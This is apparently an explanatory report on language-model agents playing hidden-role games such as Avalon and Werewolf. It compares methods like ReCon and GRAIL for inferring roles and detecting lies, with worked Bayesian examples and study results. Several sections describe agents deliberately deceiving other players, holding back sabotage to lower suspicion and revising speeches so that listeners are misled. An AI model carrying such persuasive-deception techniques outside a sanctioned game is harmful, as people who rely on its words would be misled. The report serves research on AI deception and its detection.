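# Belief reasoning by language-model agents in hidden-role games, and whether it helps liars or lie detectors more

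## Hidden-role games and the two sides in them

A hidden-role game, or social deduction game, secretly divides its players into two sides, who then talk, vote and act. Members of the smaller side know each other, while most members of the larger side know only their own role. The smaller side wins by passing for members of the larger side, which wins by identifying them. Well-known examples are Werewolf (also called Mafia), The Resistance: Avalon and the video game Among Us. This report calls the smaller side the "evil side", whether its members are werewolves, mafiosi, spies or impostors, and calls their opponents the "good side".

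Since 2023, researchers have had large language models play these games against each other in ordinary language. Some have given the models explicit steps for working out what the other players believe, and they report improvements at both lying and catching liars, sometimes from the same step.

### The rules of three games

Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, devised Mafia in the 1980s, and Andrew Plotkin gave it its werewolf theme in 1997. Play alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves secretly agree on a victim. In the morning the survivors learn who died, argue about who the werewolves might be, and vote to eliminate one suspect, who may well be innocent. The villagers win when they have eliminated every werewolf, and the werewolves win when they equal the villagers in number, since the villagers can then no longer outvote them.

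Most versions add special roles on the good side. The seer (Mafia's detective) picks one player each night and learns whether that player is a werewolf. The witch has two potions for the whole game, one that saves the night's victim and one that kills any player she chooses. A seer who announces a finding gives the village reliable information but also shows the werewolves whom to kill next. A werewolf can also claim to be the seer and accuse a villager.

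In Avalon, every player stays in until the end. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-player game with three good players and two evil ones, in which the side that takes three out of five quests wins. The quests need teams of two, three, two, three and three players in turn. A leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and all five vote on it openly. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a card for success or failure. Good players must play success; evil players may play either. One failure card makes the quest fail. The players learn how many failure cards came up, but not who played them. If the vote goes against the team, the next player proposes another, and the evil side wins after five rejections in a row.

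How much a failed quest reveals to a good player depends on whether they were on it. Suppose the first quest, with two players on it, fails with a single failure card. A good player who stayed at home can rule out only one of the six possible pairs of evil players. A good player who went on the quest knows that their partner is evil, which leaves three pairs. The others learn little from that player's accusation, though, because the evil partner will make the same one in return. Three-player quests are harder still, because only one team of three contains no evil player. The good side needs three successes, so it must win at least one of these quests, either by finding that team or because an evil player on the quest held back the failure card to keep their cover.

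Two special roles in Avalon complicate this by giving the good side something to hide and the evil side something to detect. Merlin is a good player who knows who the evil players are. The Assassin is an evil player who, if the good side completes three quests, names one player as Merlin, and a correct guess wins the game for the evil side. With three good players, a random guess is right one time in three. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without seeming to know too much, and ordinary good players often pretend to hold secret information so that the Assassin will pick them, as Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) point out in *AvalonBench*.

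Published experiments vary these rules. Light and colleagues let the fifth proposal for a quest go through without a vote, which removes the evil side's win by rejection. In *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used six players and added two roles. Percival is a good player who knows that two particular people are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which. Morgana is an evil player who tries to pass for Merlin.

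In Among Us, a crew does tasks aboard a spaceship while one or more impostors among them sabotage the ship and kill crew members out of sight. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whether to eject someone. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win mainly by killing until they match the crew in number.

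### What the games have in common

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formally define this shared structure in *Hidden-Role Games*. At the start, the game randomly divides players into two teams with exactly opposed interests. Everyone on one team knows which side each player is on, but at least one member of the other team, the good side, does not. The good side can therefore still include a Merlin or a seer.

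The evil side's knowledge gives it a large advantage. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2006) analysed a simple version of Mafia with no detective, in which even perfect players can do no better than vote at random. For an even chance of winning, the evil side needs a membership proportional only to the square root of the number of players, or around 50 mafiosi among 10,000. A detective gives the good side a little reliable information, and the evil side then needs a fixed share of all the players to keep its chances even.

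Most of the information in a real game is unreliable because it comes as speech. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning that it carries no direct penalty and commits the speaker to nothing. Under the rules in Dized's *The Resistance*, an online guide to Avalon, players may lie about their role, loyalty and beliefs, and are forbidden only to show their card. Votes and quest cards differ because they change the course of the game, and a liar who uses them badly is worse off. *Machine Learning in a Social Deduction Game* (Aristi Reina, Issleib and von Stengel, 2026) draws a similar contrast in the card game it studies: human players may argue as much as they like, but the others learn more from the cards they declare and the player they pick next.

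An evil player also needs some idea of how an honest one behaves. Carminati and colleagues assume that the evil side knows the good side's strategy in advance. They show that if the evil side had to choose its strategy first, the good players could agree on a passphrase unknown to the evil side, say it in the first round, and identify everyone who did not. Optimal play in these games probably involves messages that look nothing like natural language, such as cryptographic protocols, so we cannot use an equilibrium calculation to predict how agents that argue in English will fare.

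Hidden-role games are useful for research because the program that deals the roles can record them. Outside a game, it is often hard to establish what a speaker knew when they said something false. *MindGames*, the report on a 2025 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a typical arrangement in which the software logs each player's role, what that player could see in public and in private, and every action, so that anyone can score the game afterwards. *MindGames* (2026) includes 6,214 games of six-player Mafia recorded this way. A complete log does not guarantee a meaningful ranking, however. A few of the competing models made so many invalid moves in Mafia that agents' places on the leaderboard depended partly on outlasting other agents' errors.

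### How a language model plays

A program runs the game and, whenever a language-model player must act, sends the model a block of text and waits for a reply. In the set-up that Light and colleagues built, the text contains, in order, the rules, the player's role and private knowledge, a summary of the game so far, a transcript of the current discussion, and a request for a particular action, such as proposing a team. The model answers in prose, and a second model call turns a sentence like "I would choose players 1, 3 and 4" into something the game can execute. This step never failed in pilot runs. Wang and colleagues instead had their agents put votes in square brackets. ChatGPT and Claude kept to the required formats more than 90% of the time, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 consistently failed to.

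Discussion works similarly. The players speak in a fixed order, and the program adds each statement to the transcript that the next player receives. A five-player game can run to 5,000 words of talk even if everybody keeps to two sentences a turn, which was more than the models of 2023 could comfortably handle. Light and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite its own summary after every round. They also gave it only the quest results, not the record of who had voted for which team, because the simple bots it played against ignored voting too. This made the comparison with the bots fair, but it deprived the agents of evidence that a human player would rely on heavily.

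Many agents also keep their private reasoning separate from what they say to other players. Wang and colleagues prompt each agent to plan its strategy privately and then speak publicly, and the other players receive only the speech. The private text lets an agent reason about its secrets without revealing them, and it gives researchers a record of the apparent purpose of a lie. Wang and colleagues found that this text consistently matched the agents' interests in the game, but conceded that it is difficult to tell whether such reasoning is genuine.

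The usual baseline in these experiments is chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from 2022 that has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. In the zero-shot form, which Light and colleagues used, the prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step but no worked examples. A chain-of-thought agent has the same rules, role and history as a more elaborate one, and it can consider what the others believe, but it isn't told to. An improvement over this baseline is evidence that telling the agent to reason about beliefs helps, provided that both agents run on the same model and the improvement doesn't come merely from extra model calls. The baseline has also become stronger over time. One of the agents that Aristi Reina and colleagues tested in 2026 runs on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers even without a prompt to do so.

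Early agents, which had no added belief step, were weak, especially on the good side. Light and colleagues replaced rule-based bots with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Against evil-side bots, good-side bots won 38.2% of their games and GPT-3.5 won 22.2%. In the evil role, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than the bots, winning 66.7% of its games compared with 61.8%. The bots ignore the discussion and count failure cards, so GPT-3.5 did worse at finding the evil players than a program that used much less information. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these numbers are useful mainly for showing the problem that belief reasoning was supposed to fix.

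### Theory of mind and the two orders of belief

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists developed the standard tests for it, and researchers first gave language models written versions of those tests, which were short stories about a character who holds a false belief. Hidden-role games require more because players' beliefs change with every speech and some players are trying to mislead the others.

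A first-order belief is an agent's estimate of another player's role or state of mind. In six-player Avalon, for example, Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana but not which is which. If one of them proposes a team that includes the other, the proposer must be Morgana, because Merlin knows that Morgana is evil and would never want her on a quest. An experienced human sees this at once by asking what Merlin would know, but a language-model agent playing Percival in a game that Wang and colleagues report did not.

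A second-order belief is an agent's estimate of what another player believes about the agent itself, or wants it to believe. For example, Merlin may want to object to a proposed team that has an evil player on it. If Merlin explains how it knows, the Assassin learns whom to name at the end. One of Wang and colleagues' chain-of-thought agents made this mistake by announcing that it was Merlin. To avoid it, the agent has to consider how its words will sound to the Assassin before it speaks. Wang and colleagues' method, recursive contemplation, adds this step to the prompt.

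Both sides use first-order and second-order beliefs. Merlin, a good player, needs second-order belief to survive, and the Assassin, an evil player, needs first-order belief to find Merlin. A werewolf choosing whom to accuse wants to know whom the village already suspects, and a falsely accused villager has to work out why the others doubt them. A belief module, meaning any added prompt step, outside program or training signal that makes an agent form and use such beliefs, can in principle help an agent on either side.

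If reasoning about beliefs improves both lying and detection, raw win rates cannot show which side gains more. A game like Avalon favours the evil side from the start, so its win rates combine that advantage with any effect of the belief module.

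## Working out who holds which role

Role inference means estimating players' hidden roles from what they do and say. It is the most basic kind of belief reasoning in these games, and it matters mainly to the good side, though the Assassin also needs it to find Merlin. An ideal player would list every possible assignment of roles, give each one a probability, and update these after every quest, vote and speech. Five-player Avalon is small enough that a person can do part of this by hand.

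### A worked example

Without Merlin and the Assassin, the game has three ordinary good players and two evil ones. Player A is good and knows nothing about B, C, D and E. The evil pair could be BC, BD, BE, CD, CE or DE. A has no reason yet to favour any of the six pairs, so each has a probability of 1/6. Each of the other four players is in three of the six pairs, so each has a 0.5 chance of being evil.

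To learn anything from a quest, A needs an assumption about how evil players behave. Suppose that an evil player on a quest plays a failure card with probability 0.7 and otherwise plays success to stay hidden, and that two evil players on the same quest decide independently.

B and C go on the first quest, which fails with one failure card. By Bayes' rule, A multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that this pair would have produced that result, then rescales the answers so that they add up to 1. The chances are:

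- 0.7 for BD, BE, CD and CE, because one evil player was on the quest and sabotaged it;
- 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for BC, because one of the two must have sabotaged the quest while the other held back, and it could have been either;
- 0 for DE, because two good players cannot fail a quest.

These chances add up to 3.22. The six pairs started out equally likely, so A can divide each chance by that total to get the pair's probability. B is evil in BC, BD and BE, so B's probability of being evil is (0.42 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3.22 = 0.565, and C's is the same. D is evil in BD and CD, so D's probability is (0.7 + 0.7) / 3.22 = 0.435, and E's is the same.

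A, B and D go on the second quest, which also fails with one failure card. A did not play the card, so A knows it came from B or D. The same calculation, starting from the new probabilities, gives the last column below.

| Evil pair | At the start | Chance of first result | After first quest | Chance of second result | After second quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.167 | 0.42 | 0.130 | 0.7 | 0.1875 |
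| BD | 0.167 | 0.7 | 0.217 | 0.42 | 0.1875 |
| BE | 0.167 | 0.7 | 0.217 | 0.7 | 0.3125 |
| CD | 0.167 | 0.7 | 0.217 | 0.7 | 0.3125 |
| CE | 0.167 | 0.7 | 0.217 | 0 | 0 |
| DE | 0.167 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Adding up the probabilities of the pairs that contain each player now gives B a 0.6875 probability of being evil, C and D 0.5 each, and E 0.3125.

The answer depends on the assumed sabotage rate. If evil players always sabotaged, BC would have produced two failure cards on the first quest and BD two on the second. Only BE and CD would remain, and all four players would be back at 0.5. If evil players sabotaged half the time, B would be at 0.75 and E at 0.25. An agent can therefore do the arithmetic perfectly and still misjudge B and E because it has the wrong idea of how its opponents play. (C and D come out at 0.5 whatever the rate.)

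A also needs to keep the probabilities of the pairs, because the four individual probabilities lose information. Suppose A had to pick a team of three at this point. A, B and E would be a better team than A, C and E, even though B is the most suspicious player and C is tied with D as the least suspicious after E. A, B and E is clean if the evil pair is CD, which has a probability of 0.3125, while A, C and E is clean only if the evil pair is BD, which has a probability of 0.1875.

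The example uses only quest results. A real player would also consider who proposed each team, who voted for it, and who defended whom afterwards. There is no simple formula for how likely an evil player is to say a particular sentence, and the methods below differ mostly in how they handle this.

### Asking the model to guess

The simplest approach is to add a step to the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' recursive contemplation (ReCon), the model guesses each player's role before it drafts a speech. It can use anything in the transcript, including a contradiction or a suspicious silence. But it updates its guesses in prose, and nothing forces them to be consistent with each other or with the number of evil players.

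*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a puzzle that language models can get wrong. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and then Carol and Dave's quest fails. Each failed quest must have included an evil player, so both evil players are among those four and Eve must be good. The versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both missed this. One wrong answer printed in the paper gives every player a 0.5 chance of being evil because it says each appears in half of the possible pairs, when each actually appears in four of the ten. Larger models solved the puzzle but had more trouble as games got longer and the players began to talk.

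The puzzle requires only counting and knowledge of the rules, not insight into anyone's mind. A model can fail at Avalon because it miscounts or doesn't know the rules, or because it misreads people, and its win rate doesn't show which. Avalon-ToM-Bench, a 2026 benchmark covering 28 models, measures knowledge of the rules separately from reasoning about minds.

Agents have particular trouble with long games. Rahimirad and colleagues treated each agent's vote on a proposed team as a prediction of whether the team included an evil player. They scored the votes with F1, which falls when an agent approves a team with an evil player or rejects a team without one. OpenAI's o4-mini and a ReCon agent both scored lower in the fifth round, when they had the most evidence but also the longest transcript. *InMind* (2025), which tested models on 30 recorded sessions of Avalon between humans, also reports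 serious limits in the models' reasoning about how a game develops over time.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Another approach, which predates chat models, is to let a conventional program track the probabilities. DeepRole, built by Serrino and colleagues in 2019, learned five-player Avalon by playing against itself. It combined counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that improves a strategy by estimating how much better each alternative move would have done, with neural networks that estimated the chance of winning. It kept a probability for each possible assignment of roles, like the table of pairs above, and used deduction to remove assignments that the quest results ruled out. DeepRole played both sides, and in online games with humans it did better than the human players both as a partner and as an opponent. However, it played without conversation, which makes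 Avalon a much narrower game, and it could not lie in words or catch anyone who did.

GRAIL, a system by Rahimirad and colleagues, adds language back. It plays six-player Avalon with four good players, two evil ones and no special roles, and is always on the good side. The authors say they left out roles like Merlin to concentrate on detecting deception rather than producing it.

GRAIL stores its beliefs in a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities, here the players' sides, to the rules and probabilities that constrain them. One constraint gives zero probability to any assignment that doesn't have exactly two evil players. The graph also contains an estimate of how likely each player is to be evil given all the teams, votes and quest results so far. The worked example used an assumed sabotage rate of 0.7 for this. GRAIL instead uses a small neural network, which can learn from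 the voting record that Light and colleagues withheld from their agents. The researchers trained the network on records of more than 100,000 games, without the chat, and found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough.

GRAIL combines these estimates using max-product belief propagation. For each player, this method compares the most probable assignment in which that player is evil with the most probable one in which they are good, instead of adding up all the assignments as the worked example did. GRAIL uses it because it copes better with strict constraints like the number of evil players, but it discards some information. In the worked example, BE and CD tie for first place, so an exact version of this method would put all four players at 0.5, whereas addition puts B at 0.6875.

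The language model reads the chat and judges whether GRAIL's suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program turns these answers into prior probabilities of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β and 0.5, respectively. The value of β is close to zero early in the game and grows later. The researchers ask only for a direction because language models handle numbers unreliably. The language model also writes GRAIL's speeches, using the updated beliefs. A fixed rule chooses GRAIL's moves, proposing or approving a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil.

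Rahimirad and colleagues tested four copies of each good-side agent against two copies of each evil-side agent. The table gives the good side's win rate over 20 games per pairing. ReCon and GRAIL both ran on GPT-4.1.

| Good side | Random evil players | ReCon as evil | DeepSeek-R1 as evil | o4-mini as evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
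| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% |

The comparison between GRAIL and ReCon is the most informative because the two share a language model and differ in how they form beliefs and choose moves. GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and ReCon won 34. The paper also claims that GRAIL consistently outperformed DeepSeek-R1, but R1 won 57 of its 80 games, and a difference of three games could easily be chance. GRAIL's clearer advantage over R1 is that it generated less than a tenth as much text per round as any of the other language-model agents.

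In the same table, all four good teams did worst against evil agents using ReCon, which prompts them to consider how others will take their words. This is only weak evidence that belief prompts help liars, because the three language-model opponents ran on different models. The paper also warns that differences between the good and evil prompts make the two roles hard to compare.

Adding a single GRAIL player to the good team does little. When GRAIL players replaced the good team's ReCon players one at a time, the team's win rate against o4-mini was 25% with zero or one GRAIL player, 65% with two, and 90% with three or four. Against ReCon it rose more slowly, from 15% to 45%. The likely reason is that six players vote on each proposed team, so one well-informed player can't approve a team of good players or block one that includes an evil player alone. Others have to vote the same way, and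 according to the GRAIL paper, the agent often fails to convey its reasoning persuasively and its messages become repetitive.

The difference between the two approaches was clearer with smaller models. When Rahimirad and colleagues replaced the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with its 70-billion and 8-billion versions, the reasoning agent became much weaker. GRAIL was far less sensitive to size, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model it won more often than the reasoning agent did with the 70-billion-parameter R1. The researchers also tested GRAIL's components separately. When it used only the language model's guesses, its performance fell sharply as the model shrank. The graph alone still won 75% of its games on the smallest model. The full system did best, so the chat contained useful information, but the teams, votes and quest results were enough to win most games against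 these opponents.

Larger models did not always help the agents without a graph, either. The reasoning agent won less often with the 405-billion-parameter Llama than with the 70-billion-parameter one. In the chat logs, good players gave in to evil players who just asked to join the quest. A more accurate estimate of who is evil would not necessarily fix that, because the agent also has to refuse the request.

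The researchers then had GRAIL play with people. In each game, two humans were evil, a third was good, and three copies of an agent filled the other good seats. None of the 44 participants knew that AI agents were playing. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL's votes were also better predictions than those of the good human players. The researchers call GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study, and the result is impressive for such a cheap system. But the humans were novices, every winning team included a human, and the study had no all-human good teams for comparison.

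Against humans, GRAIL's beliefs were less certain than against language models, and its reading of the chat made more difference. The authors conclude that humans are better at deception than the language-model agents they tested. But the humans may simply have played differently from the agents, in ways that made their roles harder to infer with the graph, whether or not they lied better. Either way, the 75% win rate against other agents probably overstates how well the method would do against good liars.

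Avalon also suits this method unusually well because a failed quest is hard evidence. Werewolf villagers have to rely mostly on speech and votes, and *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that its good-side agents' beliefs were often nearly uniform when a decision was due. Another option is to train the language model itself, as *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did with annotated Avalon dialogue.

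### Whether agents act on the beliefs they state

In GRAIL, a fixed rule turns beliefs into votes, so its votes always follow from its beliefs. A prompted agent has no such rule, so it might write that B is probably evil and then vote for a team that includes B. Its written belief would then not explain its play, and improving the belief might not improve the play.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether a model's answers are consistent enough to be attributed to a belief. One of their three settings is Werewolf. They take transcripts of games between leading models from the data-science platform Kaggle, show a model what one non-werewolf player could see, and ask about another player, the target, in 16 ways. Some questions ask for the probability that the target is the werewolf. Others ask for a decision, such as whether the model would vote to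 eliminate the target if this were the last round. Others specify a bet, a probability threshold, or how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Several of these questions are equivalent for a rational player. For example, acting whenever the probability exceeds one third is the same as treating a missed werewolf as twice as bad as a wrong accusation.

If the model has something like a belief, one number per case should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z, a value between 0 and 1 that they infer from some of the answers and use to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision they assume that

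logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

α and β are constants for each question. α sets the level of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and β sets how sharply it switches. With a large β the model behaves almost as if it had a fixed threshold, and with β near zero its decisions have nothing to do with its belief. The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could fit any behaviour at all and the fit would then prove nothing.

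Across the three settings, which also included medical screening and predicting the results of social science experiments, the inferred belief fitted the most capable models well. It put pairs of their unseen answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The fit was much worse for less capable models, whose decisions rose only weakly and noisily with the inferred belief. Smolin and Wilder also found that the probability a model states outright is a fairly good measure of its underlying belief, especially in stronger models. This is useful for logging agents' suspicions during a game.

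The test shows that capable models are consistent but not that they are right, because a model that always suspected the wrong player could pass. The models also read games that others had played and answered questions privately, so they didn't have to accuse anyone aloud or risk being eliminated for it.

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) presents a tool that questions agents while they play. After every public statement in a seven-player game of Mafia, the tool copies each living agent's conversation and, in the copy, asks the agent whom it suspects, what role it thinks each player has and how confident it is. The questions and answers never enter the history that the agent plays from. To check whether the questioning affected the games, the researchers ran 120 games with it and 120 without. The mafia won 84 games with questioning and 89 without, a difference small enough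 to be chance.

Their most relevant results come from 30 games in Russian between DeepSeek agents. In 176 of 204 votes (86.3%), good players voted for the person they had just ranked as most suspicious, compared with 23.5% for a random choice. The agents were overconfident about roles. In the 722 role guesses they rated at least 80% certain, their average stated confidence was 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the guesses were correct. In the first round, more than nine in ten guesses were "unknown", and agents identified the mafia 1.5% of the time. In the second round they identified the mafia 62.5% of the time, though a third of the games had ended by then.

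Agents were worse at estimating other players' beliefs. They predicted 1,105 times that another player suspected them, but that player reported suspecting them in only 420 of those cases. An innocent player that overestimates suspicion might waste its speeches defending itself.

In 28 votes, agents didn't follow their suspicions. In one recorded game, an agent called Gray correctly reported that Logan was mafia and also reported that Bailey was a villager, but then voted for Bailey. In the same game, Bailey ranked Logan as the top suspect until Finley, another mafia player, joined Logan in criticising Gray. Bailey then ranked Gray first and voted for Gray, although its separate role report still called Gray a villager with 75% confidence. Whether Bailey acted on its beliefs depends on whether the ranking or the role report counts as its belief.

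Karpov and colleagues tried to measure how much individual decisions matter by rewinding games to a vote and replacing what the voter said. They played out 20 versions of each statement, including the original, once each. The villagers won 3 of 60 replays in three cases where a voter had correctly identified at least one mafia member but voted for an innocent player, compared with 17 of 60 after three decisions chosen at random. This may mean that one better statement can rarely rescue a game that is already going badly, but the samples are tiny, several came from the same game, and the replays changed both the wording and the vote.

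The agents' reports are also noisy. When the researchers asked agents the same questions five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Most of the disagreement came in the introductions and at night, when agents had little information, so it matters less for the votes. But a single suspicion stated early in the game is a very unreliable record of what an agent believes.

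The most extreme case of misplaced confidence comes from outside hidden-role games. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and a player wins by capturing whichever piece holds it. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The main model tested was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. Over 80 games against a fixed program, it made 62 captures on squares where it had put the probability at 0.5 or more, and one of them took the royal piece. The count was 0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in a second batch, which Joshi ran to check the first.

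The model's moves matched its beliefs, since a player who thinks a piece is probably royal should capture it. Its beliefs were wrong, though Joshi describes the result as a mismatch between belief and action. The 1-in-62 figure may not generalise. An opponent is unlikely to leave its royal piece where it can be taken, so captures are a biased sample. Flash-Lite also had the worst-calibrated confidence of 15 models in a separate comparison that Joshi cites. Four other set-ups, using stronger Gemini models and GPT-5 mini, showed the same pattern more weakly, with only 8 to 24 captures each.

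These three studies suggest that capable models have more trouble forming accurate beliefs than acting on them, since their decisions usually follow from what they believe. That favours methods like GRAIL's, which improve the beliefs directly. It also helps the evil side, because an opponent who can change what such an agent believes can usually change how it votes.

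## Reasoning about how one's own words will be taken

In the worked example, A treated quest results as evidence about B. An evil B who expects this can choose cards and speeches for their effect on A. To do that well, B needs second-order beliefs, which here are beliefs about what A thinks of B and how A will interpret B's next move.

### Holding back a failure card

Take the first quest of that example again, before anyone has played a card. A gives each of the other four players a 0.5 chance of being evil, and B and C go on the quest. Suppose that B is evil, C is good, and B plays success to stay hidden. The quest succeeds, and A updates as before, assuming that evil players sabotage with probability 0.7. The chances of a success are:

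- 1 for DE, because two good players went on the quest;
- 0.3 for BD, BE, CD and CE, because the one evil player on the quest had to hold back;
- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for BC, because both had to hold back.

These add up to 2.29, and the three pairs that include B account for 0.69 of that. A's suspicion of B therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.69 / 2.29 = 0.30. If A instead expects evil players to be patient and assumes a sabotage rate of 0.3, the same success lowers its suspicion only to 0.44.

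| Sabotage rate that A assumes | Suspicion of B after a success | Suspicion of B after one failure card |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | cannot happen |

B gains most by holding back from sabotage when A doesn't expect it. One success clears B completely if A thinks evil players always sabotage, but gives A no evidence if A thinks they never do. So B has to estimate how A thinks evil players behave, as well as how suspicious A already is. The same reasoning helps A, because the sabotage rate A should assume depends on how B expects A to interpret a success.

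Holding back also has drawbacks. The good side needs three successful quests and now has one. And since A knows that two of the four other players are evil, suspecting B and C less means suspecting D and E more. At an assumed rate of 0.7, A's suspicion of D and of E rises to 0.70 each, and one of them is B's partner.

In AVCORP, a set of annotated games from Saad and colleagues, evil players may pass a quest to protect their cover. After each round, one good player in each game, the Investigator, makes A's problem explicit by writing down what it thinks a suspect wants it to believe and why. In one sample, a two-player quest fails, a good player accuses one of its members, and the accused deflects. The Investigator concludes that the accused is counting on the ambiguity to delay a firm accusation. It records this kind of belief only for players it already strongly suspects, which keeps the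 record short but would leave out B if holding back the card had kept B from strong suspicion.

A could go on to ask what B thinks A thinks B wants, and so on. Saad and colleagues stop at two levels because behavioural models suggest that people mostly do. Alon points out in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, however, that agents that stop at a fixed depth can be manipulated by agents that go deeper.

### Recursive contemplation

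ReCon, the method of Wang and colleagues, applies second-order belief to speech. Before speaking, a ReCon agent works through four prompts that cover five steps. In the equations below, H is the public record of the game, I is the agent's role and private information, G is its latest guesses about the others' roles, and p is the task, such as discussing a proposed team. The sign ~ means that the model generates the left side from everything listed after the vertical bar.

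1. Guess the roles: G′ ~ FirstOrder( · | H, I, G). The model updates its earlier guesses and marks each one "certain" or "unknown". It keeps the new guesses for its next turn.
2. Think privately: T ~ Think( · | H, I, G′, p). The model plans its strategy and considers who might be lying.
3. Draft a speech: S ~ Speak( · | T, G′, H, I, p).
4. Imagine the reaction: O ~ SecondOrder( · | S, I, H). The model considers how a player in each role, good and evil, would take the draft, and whether the draft gives away its own role.
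5. Revise: T′, S′ ~ Refine( · | T, S, H, O, I, p). The model rewrites both the private thought and the speech.

The program then adds only the revised speech to the public record (H ← H ∪ {S′}). Wang and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 formulation and steps 4 and 5 refinement.

In ReCon's equations, the second-order step receives the draft, the agent's private information and the public record, but not the role guesses from step 1. The model therefore imagines how "the Assassin" would take the speech, even if it already suspects Player 5 and could consider what Player 5 has been saying. The agent keeps its role guesses for the next turn but not O, so it checks each draft without building up a picture of how its reputation has changed.

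This check matters a lot for Merlin. The chain-of-thought Merlin described earlier objected to a team by announcing that it was Merlin. A ReCon Merlin in the same position expressed doubts about the team without revealing how it knew. Wang and colleagues credit both the private thought, which helps keep secrets out of the draft, and the revision, which lets the model remove any that remain.

When Merlin hides what he knows from the Assassin, he can also end up hiding it from his allies. In a complete game that Wang and colleagues print, Morgana opens by proposing a team of herself and Percival. Merlin replies that the players are still getting to know one another and that a different team might be safer, which is too vague to help either the Assassin or Percival. Percival, who has to tell Merlin from Morgana, says he prefers Morgana's proposal and votes for it. The other players happened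 to reject it.

Besides counting wins, Wang and colleagues compared the agents' responses directly. They ran 20 full games on ChatGPT, and each time a good player had to respond, they generated one response each from ReCon, ReCon without formulation, ReCon without refinement, and plain chain-of-thought prompting, for a total of more than 2,300 responses. GPT-4 then read pairs of responses to the same prompt and chose the better one on each of six criteria: concealment, logic, contribution to the team's success, persuasiveness, information and creativity.

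ReCon beat chain-of-thought on all six measures, but its persuasiveness was lower than the researchers expected. They attributed this to formulation, the step in which agents plan privately before they speak. Agents that did this made shorter speeches, with fewer rousing lines about defeating evil together.

In one published comparison, GPT-4 judged two speeches by Percival about a proposed team of Player 2 and Player 3, who were the Assassin and Morgana, both evil. The chain-of-thought Percival supported the team and agreed that it would be good to include at least one evil player "for balance". The ReCon Percival suggested adding Player 4, who was good. GPT-4 preferred the ReCon speech for concealment, logic, contribution and creativity, but found the chain-of-thought speech more persuasive and more informative. Because that speech supported an evil team, delivering it more persuasively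 would have done more harm to Percival's own side.

This comparison is weak evidence about how listeners take a speech, because GPT-4 was a spectator and nobody checked whether any player had changed their mind. For every criterion except concealment, GPT-4 was also given the private thoughts, which the other players never see. All the responses came from the good side, so the comparison doesn't cover lying.

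Wang and colleagues also removed parts of ReCon one at a time, and each removal lowered the win rate on both sides. The two perspective-taking steps (guessing the others' roles and imagining how they would take the draft) mattered most for the good side, while the refinement pass mattered more for the evil side. This may be because a good player's main problem is working out whom to trust, while an evil player already knows who everyone is and mostly needs to avoid saying something incriminating.

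There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, the researchers tested the good side against chain-of-thought opponents and the evil side against ReCon opponents, so the two sets of results don't share a baseline. Second, in the runs described as ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 wrote the first thoughts and drafts, and GPT-4 refined them. If the cut-down versions kept this arrangement, removing the refinement pass also removed the stronger model. Wang and colleagues found that a good side running chain-of-thought entirely on GPT-4 won less than half as often as ReCon, so GPT-4 alone doesn't explain ReCon's overall advantage. They report no similar check for the evil side.

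These 2023 results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Current models might not need a separate prompt to notice that "I am Merlin" is a bad thing to say. The evil agents also had little reason to try B's trick with the quest card, because their prompt told them to sabotage by default, even if it risked exposing them.

Researchers still use the method, however. Saad and colleagues ran a version of ReCon on GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, to write the Investigator's reasoning in AVCORP. ReCon's second pass originally had the speaker consider how listeners would take its words. Saad and colleagues changed it to have the Investigator consider how suspects want their words to be taken, then check that the evidence is sufficient and agrees with earlier rounds.

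### Planning a speech to lower suspicion

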